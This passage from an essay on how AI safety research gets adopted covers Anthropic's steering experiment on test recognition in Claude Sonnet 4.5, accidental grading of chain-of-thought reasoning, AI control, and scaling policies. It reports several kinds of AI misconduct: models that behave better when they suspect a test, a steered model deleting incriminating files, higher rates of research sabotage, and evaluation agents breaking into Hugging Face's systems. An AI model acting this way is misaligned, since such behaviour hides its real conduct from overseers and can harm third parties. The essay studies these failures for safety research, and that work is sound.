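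They then chose 14 directions in the model's activations that might represent the model recognizing a test. Ten were features, and the other four came from pairs of contrasting prompts. For example, they subtracted the activations for "The following is a real scenario" from those for "The following is a fictional scenario". They ran the scenarios again while pushing the activations away from one of these directions at every token, which is known as *steering*.

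Steering against any of the 14 made the model mention tests much less often. For some directions, misaligned actions also rose above zero, to a maximum of 8–9%, though most gave between 1% and 5% or stayed at zero. When the researchers steered against ten randomly chosen features instead, they saw no misaligned actions at all, so the increase was not just what happens when someone disturbs a network. They repeated the experiment on two other sets of tests:

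| Test | Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test | Misaligned actions, no steering | Misaligned actions, with steering | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 artificial scenarios | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9% | About 11% |
| 50 research sabotage prompts | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

Anthropic's experiment is good evidence that the 0% rate of misbehaviour was partly due to the model recognising the test, but it doesn't establish the rate in ordinary use. The 8–9% rate under steering is the highest result from 14 directions, and the researchers had adjusted the strength of the steering to make its effects as visible as possible without badly damaging the output. Steering may also have weakened the model's reasoning. The researchers raise this explanation for the scenario with the incriminating files, in which the steered model deleted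 them without discussing whether it should. On the other hand, steering may not have removed all recognition of the test, in which case the rate could be too low.

Other evidence was reassuring. The difference between 9 and 11 cases in 100 means little, but the gap on research sabotage, a few percent against more than 40%, suggests that Sonnet 4.5 really had improved. When steering did produce bad behaviour, the model mostly went along with harmful instructions and didn't pursue goals of its own. Anthropic found no sign that it was trying to fool its testers, and suggested that recognising a test may simply make its ethical principles more prominent.

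Interpretability added less here than is usually claimed. Anyone who read the transcripts could see that the model suspected a test, because it said so. Interpretability showed how far the model's behaviour depended on that suspicion, including in cases where the model didn't mention it. In the scenario with the files, the unsteered model didn't mention a test when it refused to delete them, and steering still reversed its decision.

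This work had an unusually short route. The users were colleagues who needed to interpret a test before a release, and the researchers had the unreleased model, its earlier versions and its activations. Hardly any outsider has all of these. The audit did, however, include a method from an outside company, Goodfire, which exaggerates the differences between two models. At each step a language model gives every possible next token a score, and the method adjusts the scores:

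amplified score = new model's score + α × (new model's score − old model's score)

When α is zero, the amplified model is the same as the new model, and larger values exaggerate whatever has changed. The amplified version of Sonnet 4.5 mentioned tests more often, and often earlier in its response. Anthropic could apply the method to models it already had, without training anything, which must have made it easier to try.

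The result didn't stop Anthropic from releasing Sonnet 4.5, but it did change how the company treated its tests. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the system card for a later model, Claude Haiku 4.5, in which Anthropic declined to report full results for scenarios involving blackmail, murder and financial crimes because the model often recognised them as tests. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* includes the steering experiment again.

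### Advice about written reasoning

Another piece of advice, to avoid training on a model's reasoning, has a more mixed record. Many models write out their reasoning, or *chain of thought*, before they answer, and a person or another AI system can read it for signs of bad intentions. Developers could lose this source of evidence by training on the reasoning. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader also reads the reasoning and penalises plans to cheat, the model may learn to leave the plan out and cheat anyway.

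OpenAI gave a warning of this kind in *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* in March 2025. In July, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called readable reasoning a "fragile opportunity" for safety. Its authors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute. Few safety papers have had so many potential users among their authors, so making developers aware of the advice was hardly an obstacle.

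In May 2026, OpenAI reported that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of several models during reinforcement learning, including GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 mini, but not GPT-5.5. It had found no clear loss of monitorability but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. OpenAI said it still aimed to avoid grading models' reasoning during this training.

Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5 also refers to a practice of not training on the chain of thought. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the non-profit research group Redwood Research, lists several lapses. Miscommunication caused one with Claude Opus 4, and a technical error caused another late in the training of Opus 4.6. A separate error, which went unnoticed for a long time, exposed the reasoning in about 8% of training episodes and affected Opus 4.6, Sonnet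 4.6 and Mythos. Redwood argued that Anthropic should have reworked its process after discovering the earlier error in Opus 4.6.

Google DeepMind employees signed the joint paper too, but their signatures don't commit the company to a training practice.

OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted the advice and completed every step except the last, which was to keep following it reliably. To fix this, OpenAI used an automatic system that detects when a grader can see the reasoning, and the system revealed mistakes in the company's earlier training runs.

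Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examined OpenAI's claim that accidentally grading chains of thought in training had probably done little damage. The reviewer largely agreed, and estimated that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the news had caused. The remaining worry was about rare but important statements. For example, GPT-5.4 Thinking might have mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the attempts that the faulty grader saw, and got a lower score each time. That grader scored 1.5% of all attempts, so the penalty would affect only 15 attempts in a million. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake.) OpenAI's measurements could miss an effect that small, but training runs are so large that it might still teach the model to stop mentioning the wish. The reviewer put the chance that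 the model had learned to suppress anything of this sort at perhaps 3%.

Outsiders can't settle the matter, because the answer depends on the amount of reinforcement learning, which OpenAI treats as commercially sensitive. Even perfect compliance wouldn't guarantee readable reasoning. Training on a model's final answers can also change its reasoning, and a new model may pick up bad habits if developers train it on an old model's outputs. Redwood Research therefore warned against focusing too heavily on this one practice, however widely developers adopt it.

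### Papers or incidents?

Developers had plenty of research on monitoring by the summer of 2026, but OpenAI expanded its own monitoring to its current level only after a security incident that July. AI agents in one of its cybersecurity evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI said this incident "added urgency" to its work on safeguards, as did early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might have critical cyber capabilities.

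OpenAI was already monitoring the activities it considered riskiest, mainly internal use and reinforcement learning of its frontier models, but not every training run or use of a model with tools. After the incident, it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for any model at least as capable as its earlier model Sol. On 7 August, when it concluded that Astra might be critical, it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

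OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a smaller case with a similar pattern. Staff trying out a model built for long tasks saw failures that the existing tests had missed. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, and added monitoring that follows a whole sequence of actions. OpenAI found that improvements on these tests were associated with safer behaviour in actual use.

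So incidents seem to explain the timing and extent of the expansion better than papers do, though papers may have made it possible. OpenAI's new system reads both activations and written reasoning, and researchers had published work on both before July. OpenAI credited no particular paper in its announcement, and it's impossible to tell how much longer the company would have needed without that research. The evidence also comes from one company's account of its own decisions. But it fits the earlier point that people in a crisis turn to ideas that already exist, and it gives outside researchers a reason to finish and document a method even when no developer wants it yet.

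### Working inside or outside a developer

Researchers can shorten the route to getting a result used by going to work for an AI developer. Shlegeris and Greenblatt recall in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* that Redwood Research seriously considered closing after its first paper on *AI control*, which looks for safeguards that would prevent a catastrophe even if an AI system were trying to cause one. Under this plan, staff would publish the paper, get people interested, and then join AI companies to put the ideas into practice. They decided against it for several reasons, according to Greenblatt, who still thinks the plan was reasonable.

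Redwood's later work gives a reason to stay outside AI companies, whether or not that reason was decisive then. Its reviewer wants the companies to get outside feedback on their models' risks, and to be accountable to someone external for whether their evidence supports their claims, which their own staff can't provide. OpenAI's post on accidental grading lacked important information when Redwood first read it, and OpenAI added answers to Redwood's most important questions. Redwood could also publicly criticise Anthropic's procedures much more bluntly than an employee might.

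Control research also suggests that outsiders can develop an idea before developers take it up. Delaney and colleagues found no papers on control from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI up to July 2024. Anthropic's list of wanted research now has a section on control, which cites an early paper by Greenblatt and others. Redwood's staff might have made faster progress inside a developer, but they might also have ended up working on whatever the next release required.

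The main disadvantage of working outside an AI company is lack of access. Nobody outside Anthropic could have run the full audit of Sonnet 4.5, and Redwood couldn't properly calculate the effect of OpenAI's mistake. Joint projects reduce this disadvantage. One example is *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), which studies whether a model produces the right outputs for the wrong reasons. Six of its eight authors work at Apollo Research and two at OpenAI, so the team included users of the result from the start. However, an outside group that depends on a company's permission may find it harder to criticise that company.

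Whether to work at an AI developer therefore depends on the project. Someone whose method needs unreleased models, or daily attention from the people who train them, will probably achieve more there. A researcher who wants to check a developer's claims or persuade several competing companies has good reason to work elsewhere.

### What developers keep to themselves

Outside researchers could more easily choose useful projects if they knew what companies had already done. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 essay by a participant in the MATS programme, uses the term *safety hoarding* for a company's decision to hold back important safety research for commercial gain. A company might do this to be known as the only safe one, or to be ready for strict regulation before its rivals are. It might also hide a method that works but costs too much, because publishing it would lead people to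 ask why the company doesn't use it.

According to the essay, it is clearer that companies keep some safety research to themselves than why they do. Much of the reason may simply be that writing a good paper takes time and small engineering improvements may not seem worth publishing. Companies also have sound reasons for secrecy when a paper would help people defeat a safeguard or would make rivals' models more capable.

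Staff accounts of how much safety research AI companies publish differ, even within one company. Calvin French-Owen, formerly of OpenAI, wrote that most of its safety work goes unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that most of its research relevant to existential risk is published, while Steven Adler, a former employee, had met resistance to publishing work that drew attention to such risks. The *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Two Anthropic researchers said they had considerable freedom to publish, limited partly by the effort involved. Practices vary, but we can't tell from these accounts how much important work goes unpublished.

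Secrecy also makes uptake hard to judge. A company may be using an outsider's method without saying so, so silence is weak evidence of failure. Or it may have tried the method, found that it doesn't work and told nobody, leaving others to repeat the experiment. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, exists partly to help companies share safety information. In March 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft agreed through it to exchange information on threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. As far as the essay's author could tell from public information, the agreement doesn't cover methods for dealing with them.

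What companies do publish gives a partial picture of their priorities. Delaney and colleagues collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and put each into one category:

| Research area | Papers |
|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 |
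| Safety evaluations | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 |
| Honest AI | 3 |
| Safety by design, such as formal proofs about behaviour | 2 |
| Unlearning of dangerous abilities | 2 |
| Model organisms, small demonstrations of misalignment | 1 |
| Safety of many AI systems interacting | 0 |
| Control of untrusted AI systems | 0 |

Human feedback, the largest area, also has the clearest benefit to products. Interpretability, which came second, is relatively unproblematic to publish, so its position may partly reflect what companies were willing to release. The count leaves out unpublished work and work that companies released in other forms, and it gives minor and major papers equal weight.

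Delaney and colleagues looked at incentives partly to compensate for these gaps. They didn't expect companies' incentives to grow much in model organisms, safety by design and interacting AI systems, which had few or no papers and might progress slowly without support from governments, philanthropists or universities. They left control off that list although it had no papers either, and OpenAI's spending on monitoring two years later suggests they were right. One good guess doesn't validate the method, but a researcher can ask of any project whether companies would soon have their own reasons to do it if it's useful. An outsider adds little to work that companies will soon do anyway. Work they have no incentive to do may be more neglected, but that lack of incentive will also make it harder to get anyone to use it.

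### Before starting a project

The easiest precaution is to talk to the intended users before doing the work. It's better to ask them what they use now, where it fails, how much delay they would accept and who would have to approve a change than to ask whether the result would be useful, because it's easy to say yes to that. Asking about the last outside method they adopted is especially informative, since it's about something they actually did. If nobody at the company can remember one, the researcher should expect adoption to take a long time.

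Anthropic's list is useful for researchers who don't yet know anyone to ask. Besides activation monitors, it includes work on whether a model's written reasoning can be trusted, defences that adapt to attackers, and tests of whether a jailbreak would help someone do real harm. Another suggestion is to detect inputs that a strong model understands but a weak one doesn't, which nobody had explored as far as the team knew. Anthropic would like to see many of the listed problems solved but lacks the capacity to work on them. An outsider who works on one is therefore more likely to produce something that wouldn't otherwise exist, but it may also mean that no one at the company has time to adopt the result. The list collects the views of individual team members, with no promise of support, so it's sensible to check with one of them that a problem is still open.

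The researchers should then compare the new method with the existing one that is cheapest to run. For the lie detector, this might have been to ask the model a follow-up question and have a second model read its reasoning, an approach that OpenAI found can improve monitoring. If this caught 90 of the 100 planted lies, the detector's 94 would look much less impressive to an engineer, because the detector makes replies take a third longer. The detector could still be valuable if it catches different lies. If it finds 8 of the 10 that the cheaper method misses, the two together catch 98, so the researchers should report the overlap as well as the totals. A suitable proxy task would let them make this comparison early.

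A paper written for developers should also state the extra computing power a method needs, the delay it adds, any loss of quality, and the work of adapting it to each new model. It should include false alarms, which seem harmless in a small experiment. At a company with 10,000 runs a day, a detector that wrongly flags one run in a hundred will produce 100 false alerts a day. If staff need half an hour to dismiss each one, they will spend 50 hours a day on false alerts.

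## Reaching outcomes through governments and other researchers

A developer can drop a safety method it adopted voluntarily, whereas a government can require every developer to act, including those with little interest in safety. But more people usually handle research on its way into law than on its way into a product, and each of them can change it.

### From a capability test to a law

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, May 2023) proposed that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. It listed nine, including cyberattack, manipulation, help with acquiring weapons, and the ability of a model to copy itself and survive outside its developer's control. "Extreme" meant harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. The paper also called for *alignment evaluations*, which test whether a model is inclined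 to use its abilities harmfully. Worrying results would lead a developer to delay or pause training, and in a mature system an outside auditor or a regulator might have to approve a risky training run. A diagram on the first page, captioned as a theory of change, links the tests to risk assessments and then to decisions. The 21 authors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as academics and people from policy institutes.

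A test is of little use unless somebody has decided what to do about a bad result. ARC Evals, a testing group that later became the non-profit METR, addressed this in September 2023 in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*. Under such a policy, a company states which capabilities it can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would stop releasing or scaling up its models. METR credits much of the content to Paul Christiano, who was also one of Shevlane's co-authors. Anthropic had published such a policy a week earlier. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes the company's commitment to pause scaling, delay new models, or both whenever its models outgrow its safety procedures.

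This step removed the need for the regulator's approval. A company would set its own limits, run the tests and decide what the results meant, although METR asked for ways for outsiders to check and criticise this work. METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend them to replace regulation. Alignment evaluations also became less prominent. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that the most common concerns in company policies were biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Only some policies covered a model that deceives its developer.

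The UK government then took the idea into diplomacy. Its *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* records that the technology secretary asked leading companies for their safety policies, and that they published them on 27 October 2023. *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, also from the UK government, lists "responsible capability scaling" first among its nine practices. At a summit in Seoul the following May, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, by the law firm Freshfields, reports that each company agreed to say which risks it considered "intolerable", and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below that level.

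Seoul spread the idea to companies that might never have adopted it alone, but left each of them to define "intolerable". Governments did promise to work on common definitions. In the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations agreed to develop shared thresholds. Meanwhile the companies' own policies varied a good deal. By December 2025, METR could find 12 published policies, and counted how many contained each of nine elements:

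| Element | Policies containing it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
| Some form of accountability | 12 |
| A procedure for updating the policy | 12 |
| Protection of the model's weights from theft | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| A timetable for evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

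All 12 companies explained how they would change their policy, but four gave no conditions under which they would stop developing a model, even though the Seoul commitments included a promise not to develop beyond the threshold.

Europe and California wrote parts of the idea into regulation in 2025. Companies can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign must define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one tier higher than the model has reached. Yoshua Bengio, another of Shevlane's co-authors, chaired one of the groups that drafted the Code. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) goes further in one respect by requiring large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic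 risk. METR noted in 2023 that a California state senator had put out a press release discussing responsible scaling.

Getting from research paper to statute took less than two and a half years, which is very fast compared with the delays in medicine. But the provision of SB 53 that METR quotes does not specify where the threshold should be, so a developer could set it so high that almost nothing would cross it and still comply.

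Thresholds seem to have changed at least one company's behavior. OpenAI's policy, as METR quotes it, requires safeguards even during development once a model reaches the "Critical" level. That rule helps explain why the company extended its monitoring of Astra in August 2026, though the break-in at Hugging Face had already pushed it toward more monitoring.

### How the route weakened

Anthropic replaced its policy with a comprehensive rewrite, version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The new version relies more on published plans and risk reports.

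METR had already suggested an exception for competition in 2023, under which a company might keep scaling if its rivals' models posed an unacceptable risk. The company would first have to exhaust the alternatives, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the exception and that its scaling was no longer safe.

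Anthropic can reasonably defend its change on the grounds that if one cautious company stops and the others don't, the most capable models will come from less cautious companies, and the world may be no safer. But a company is most tempted to take risks when its rivals are close behind, so a pledge that lapses in a close race offers little protection when it's most needed. Both are reasons to prefer a rule that binds every developer over a promise from one.

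SB 53's duty to follow a published framework can't supply that rule, because the developer writes the framework and can rewrite it. A good test for bioweapons capability is as accurate after February 2026 as it was before, but a researcher who valued the test on the assumption that a bad result would stop Anthropic from training a model should now value it less. Researchers need to recheck routes through policy whenever the policy changes, even if the research is finished.

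### Too many layers?

Shevlane and colleagues included some of the intended users of their paper. Most people who write about AI governance have no such co-authors, and some campaigners for regulation argue that much of this research is too far from any decision to affect it. Legislators and regulators make the decisions. Advocates try to persuade them, and drafters write the proposals that advocates promote. Commentators, who criticise proposals, are further from the decision, and theorists, who offer categories, forecasts and general considerations, are furthest. A careful paper on the risks and benefits of openly released models, with no recommendation for anyone in particular, can change a law only if all the other groups do their part.

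The campaigners also argue that the field has too few advocates for its number of researchers. Research helps by making advocates more effective, so its value depends on how many advocates there are. In 2025, one advocate used public staff lists to count roughly 200 full-time governance researchers in the United States and 56 advocates. The numbers are approximate because the advocate made snap judgements about people's jobs, and the list behind the count is private.

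Suppose that each researcher makes every advocate 1% more effective. With A advocates and R researchers,

influence = A × (1 + 0.01R)

With 56 advocates and 200 researchers, influence is 168. If 122 of the researchers became equally good advocates, leaving 178 advocates and 78 researchers, influence would rise to about 317. Under this formula, the best division of a fixed workforce always has more advocates than researchers, here by 100. The same logic applies to theorists who support researchers. A theorist who makes each researcher 1% more effective is worth one extra researcher only if there are 100 researchers to help, and those researchers in turn need plenty of advocates to help. So each layer has to be large before it makes sense to hire specialists to support it.

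Researchers can reply that advocates need sound proposals to advocate. *Position* (2024), a paper calling for more technical research and talent in AI governance, warns that badly designed rules on registration, disclosure or approval before release could burden research, protect large companies from smaller competitors, and fail to make products safe.

The 1 in the formula means that an advocate with no research to draw on still does some good, and this reply is an objection to that assumption. If such an advocate achieves nothing, the 1 becomes 0, and the best split is half researchers and half advocates. If the advocate does harm by promoting bad laws, the number is negative. At −0.5, the best split has 50 more researchers than advocates. The disagreement about staffing is therefore largely about how much good uninformed advocacy would do.

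The campaigners think it would do a lot of good. In their experience, many legislators' offices lack basic facts about AI, which an advocate can explain without new research. They also think that whether a proposal passes depends more on news and political support than on its quality, and that almost any rule would be better than the present situation. The point about basic facts is convincing, but it doesn't extend to the content of a law. SB 53 leaves thresholds to developers, and politics may not be the only reason. METR said in 2023 that testing for catastrophic risks was a very new science, and that nobody could be sure of finding measures that gave early warning without constant false alarms. A legislator who wanted to set a threshold in the law would have needed better research.

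The formula also counts only one use of each piece of research. A paper can help advocates in several countries for years, while an advocate's meeting with a senator is over in half an hour. Officials also sometimes read research without an advocate's help.

Shevlane and colleagues drafted no law, so their proposal would have scored badly on a count of the layers between a paper and a decision. It still moved quickly because people who could take the next step were already involved. This is a single case, and it is well known because it succeeded, but it suggests that the kind of document matters less than whether someone is ready to use it. A governance researcher can check whether anyone is ready by listing the officials or advocates they have spoken to in the past few months and what each now plans to do differently. If the list is empty, the paper may well be several layers from a decision.

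### What researchers study and what regulators need

Even research that reaches a regulator may be about the wrong thing. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) studied generative AI papers published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six leading American universities. They used an OpenAI model to identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, then searched titles and abstracts for keywords related to high-risk uses and problems, such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright.

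They give the total number of papers as 9,439, which is probably too high. It is the sum of 8,261 generative AI papers and the 1,178 safety papers, and the larger figure appears to include the smaller one already. The main results don't depend on this total, because Strauss and colleagues calculated them after giving each institution credit only for its share of a paper's authors:

| | Companies | Universities |
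|---|---|---|
| Generative AI papers, adjusted for authorship | 1,527 | 3,578 |
| Papers on high-risk areas of real-world use | 67 | 217 |
| Share | 4% | 6% |

Only six company papers and 16 university papers studied effects on behaviour, such as persuasion and sycophancy. None examined addiction to chatbots or relationships with them, although people were already suing over such harms.

The 4% and 6% are shares of all generative AI research, including work unrelated to safety, so they don't measure how much safety research addresses real-world use. The keyword searches probably also missed some relevant papers. The medical search looked for words such as "hospital" and "clinician", so it could miss a paper about patients and diagnoses. The sample also left out non-profits and government institutes, whose work is often meant for officials. But the shares are so low that even if the searches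 missed half the research on real-world use, it would probably still be scarce at these institutions.

Strauss and colleagues conclude that regulators lack the evidence they need, but the researchers didn't ask regulators, and different regulators need different evidence. An official who enforces SB 53 or the EU's rules has to know whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability, and the pre-release testing that companies favour is suited to that. A financial regulator might want to know how often a chatbot gives customers ruinous advice, and would find much less evidence about it.

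Commercial incentives may explain part of the gap, since a company has little reason to publicise harm from its own products. Lack of data better explains why universities, which don't have that incentive, had only a slightly higher share. Companies hold the records of what users ask, how models reply and what goes wrong, and academics rarely see them. A university researcher could know which regulator needs a study and still be unable to do it. Strauss and colleagues propose that companies give samples of these records to approved academics and fuller access to auditors, and that regulators have the power to demand what they need. Companies that share would get legal protection. Strauss and colleagues run a project that promotes disclosure, so they could be expected to recommend it, but access to the records would solve a problem that researchers can't solve by planning better.

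### Written answers or future advisers

Many researchers write mainly for other researchers. The most obvious benefit is that someone builds on the result or avoids a dead end. Dafoe argued in 2020 that, at least in AI governance, the larger benefit was to the people who did the research. He contrasted two views of what a funder gets for its money.

In the *product model*, the funder pays for a written answer to an important question. This suits applied work with a well-defined goal, such as developing a vaccine. Dafoe thought people relied on the model too much, partly because researchers win grants by telling a concrete story about what their project will produce. In the *field-building model*, the funder mainly pays for a community of people who understand the subject, know one another and have enough standing for decision-makers to listen to them. For governance research, he placed 80%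 of the value outside the written product. He thought the product accounted for more of the value in technical AI safety, though still less than half.

Dafoe's main example was the attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and helped the physicist Leo Szilard see some of the dangers early. But the negotiations of 1945 and 1946 depended on things nobody could have planned for, including spying, disputes over Eastern Europe and the personalities involved. The most serious American plan needed the technical brilliance of people such as Robert Oppenheimer. Dafoe thinks that any detailed plan for controlling AI written many years ahead is almost certain to fail, but that the people who tried to write one will be better prepared when the time comes.

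Capability testing fits this model quite well, because the same people kept reappearing. Christiano helped write the 2023 paper and shaped the idea of company thresholds, and Transformer reports that he later became head of safety at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Dafoe was the founding director of the Centre for the Governance of AI before he joined Google DeepMind, according to an interview with him by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. But Dafoe also said that the product model becomes more suitable as problems grow clearer and more urgent and need a written solution. Officials need to know now what counts as a measurable tier of risk, so his 80% may be too high for today's governance research.

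A few prominent careers are weak evidence that field-building works, since talented people might have become influential anyway. Comparing people a programme narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected would give better evidence. Suppose that five years later, 10 of 40 accepted fellows are advising governments, compared with seven of 40 rejected applicants. The programme's estimated effect is then about three additional advisers, rather than 10. Evaluators would also have to find out whether those three gave better advice than the people who would otherwise have had their jobs, and whether anyone followed it. Before a single project starts, the researchers could write down which decisions it should prepare people for, then check later whether anyone consulted those people.

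Without such checks, people can use the field-building model to justify any project, because every project teaches somebody something and every workshop introduces people to one another. If nobody uses the results, the team can still say that it gained experience, and no outcome would count against that claim. The lie-detector team might point to the researcher who now leads a team elsewhere, but she would probably have learned as much about experiments from building a detector that engineers wanted. Since most competing projects provide some training, it is a reason to choose one only if that project provides better training than the others. Dafoe's advice to aim for good research products is a partial safeguard, because a project whose only value is training then looks like a bad choice from the start.

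### Bypassing universities and peer review

A field's advice is useful only if people outside the field trust it. AI safety researchers have built much of their field outside universities, with their own training programmes, funders and online forums. Transformer describes what they gained and lost by doing so.

Safety researchers who release papers before peer review mainly gain speed. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research says that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which "at the frontier is like three years in the rest of the world". Peer review also has serious problems. Reviewers in computer science are unpaid and overworked, and enough of them hand the job to ChatGPT that a major conference has publicly condemned the practice. Machine learning researchers of all kinds now release papers before review.

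Some AI safety researchers make unusually little effort to reach people outside their own circle. Krueger asked safety researchers outside academia why they didn't publish in the usual places. They told him that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, and that they were too busy. The first answer makes sense if only close colleagues will use the work, but not if the work is supposed to persuade a sceptical professor or a civil servant who has never heard of the forum where it appeared.

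Isolation also wastes effort. Some academics who study language models complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability keep rediscovering existing methods because they don't engage with earlier work. A small group of funders and employers can draw too many people towards the same few ideas. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, calls the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributes it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Coefficient Giving alone has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. It is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.

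Shared beliefs can also distort how researchers interpret their results. Transformer quotes a group of researchers who compare studies of *scheming*, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with attempts 50 years ago to teach language to apes. The ape researchers read more into their animals' behaviour than was there. The group takes scheming seriously, but worries that a close-knit community that already expects AI to go "rogue" will overinterpret ambiguous behaviour. Outsiders are more likely to question interpretations that the community finds obvious.

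These criticisms are plausible, but they rest on interviews and particular cases. Nobody in the article compares the error rates of peer-reviewed and unreviewed safety work. Repeating a random sample of experiments from each group would be a fair test. If results from the reviewed papers replicated no more often, the case for peer review would depend mainly on public trust, which still matters to a government that has to defend its decisions.

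The path from capability testing to SB 53 shows both the benefit and the drawback of close ties. A small circle of people who knew one another moved the idea between organisations within months, which a more formal process might not have managed. But METR's founder and several of its researchers came from the frontier developers whose models it tests, which makes it harder to convince outsiders that the tests are independent. Safety researchers can keep most of the speed by releasing results immediately and then paying critics from outside the community to examine those that a regulator is likely to rely on.

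## Writing the route down and estimating it

The routes behind capability testing and the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 are easy to describe because people have already followed them. A researcher choosing a project has to write its route down beforehand, when most of the links are guesses. Colleagues and intended users can then dispute the guesses one at a time, and the researcher can use rough numbers to see which guesses the choice of project depends on.

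### Two routes with missing links

The 2025 *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety* gives a short "theory of change" for most lines of work, and two of these are good to practise on. The entry on sparse coding gives the whole route in one line: get a principled decomposition of a language model's activations into atomic components, then use it to identify deception and other misbehaviour. The main tool for this is sparse autoencoders, which Anthropic used in the Sonnet 4.5 audit.

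The entry on pragmatic interpretability in the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety promises more. Researchers who apply simple tools to concrete problems can "rapidly develop monitoring and control tools" with an "immediate, measurable impact". The problems include hidden goals and *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on one narrow bad habit makes it misbehave more generally. Here is how the two routes compare with the five links:

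| Link | Sparse coding | Pragmatic interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| The result is true | Assumed, though a principled decomposition may not exist | Partly covered by tests on today's models |
| It bears on a failure that matters | Deception, but no account of how the components would reveal it | Hidden goals and emergent misalignment |
| Someone acts on it | Missing | Missing: there are tools, but nobody to run them |
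| They act in time | Missing | Speed, but no deadline |
| It would not have happened anyway | Missing | Missing |

Sparse coding makes a major assumption, which is that there is a true set of atomic components to find. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, one of the critiques in the entry, gives a reason to doubt this. If two runs on the same data produce different components, it's hard to call either set the atomic one.

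The last link deserves more attention than it gets in either entry. The survey estimates that the equivalent of 50 to 100 full-time researchers work on sparse coding, and 30 to 60 on pragmatic interpretability. Some of the people it lists under pragmatic interpretability work at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. That makes it easier to find someone who will use the research, but also more likely that a developer would do the work without outside help.

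The gaps are partly a result of the format. Arb Research, which produced the survey, spent about two hours on each entry and admits that its team specializes in almost none of the areas. Each entry also covers many projects, which may have different users. So a gap in an entry doesn't mean that the researchers have never thought about the missing link. Still, one line is enough to name a user, as in the entry on capability evaluations, where the work is meant to tell frontier developers and regulators which security measures are already necessary.

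Researchers could write down the full route to impact for a single sparse-coding project. In this invented example, three researchers build a tool that compares a model's features before and after the last stage of training and lists the features that changed most.

1. *True.* The same features have to turn up when the team trains the autoencoder again from a different random start, and the tool has to work on recent open models from three companies.
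2. *Relevant.* The failure is a model that behaves well in tests because it recognises them, and worse in real use. If some of the changed features represent being tested, an auditor can suppress them and see what the model does.
3. *Used.* The users are the people at a frontier developer who audit each model before release. One of them has agreed to try an early version, provided it runs in less than two days.
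4. *In time.* Her next audit starts in ten months, and she needs working code by month seven. The paper can wait until afterwards.
5. *Not done anyway.* The developer's own staff plan to build something similar, but not for another year.

If all five links hold, auditors of one or two releases will be less likely to mistake a model that has spotted the test for one that behaves well. The main danger is that they take a clean result as proof of safety when the autoencoder has missed the relevant feature.

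The rewritten route claims much less than the original line, since it covers a couple of audits instead of deception in general. It can be wrong in many more ways, but somebody could check most of them within a month. A team could write the last three items only after speaking to the auditor, so trying to fill them in quickly shows whether anyone has spoken to the auditor.

### Putting numbers on the links

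The five links become an estimate when each has a probability:

expected value = P(true) × P(relevant) × P(used) × P(in time) × P(not done anyway) × size of effect − expected harm

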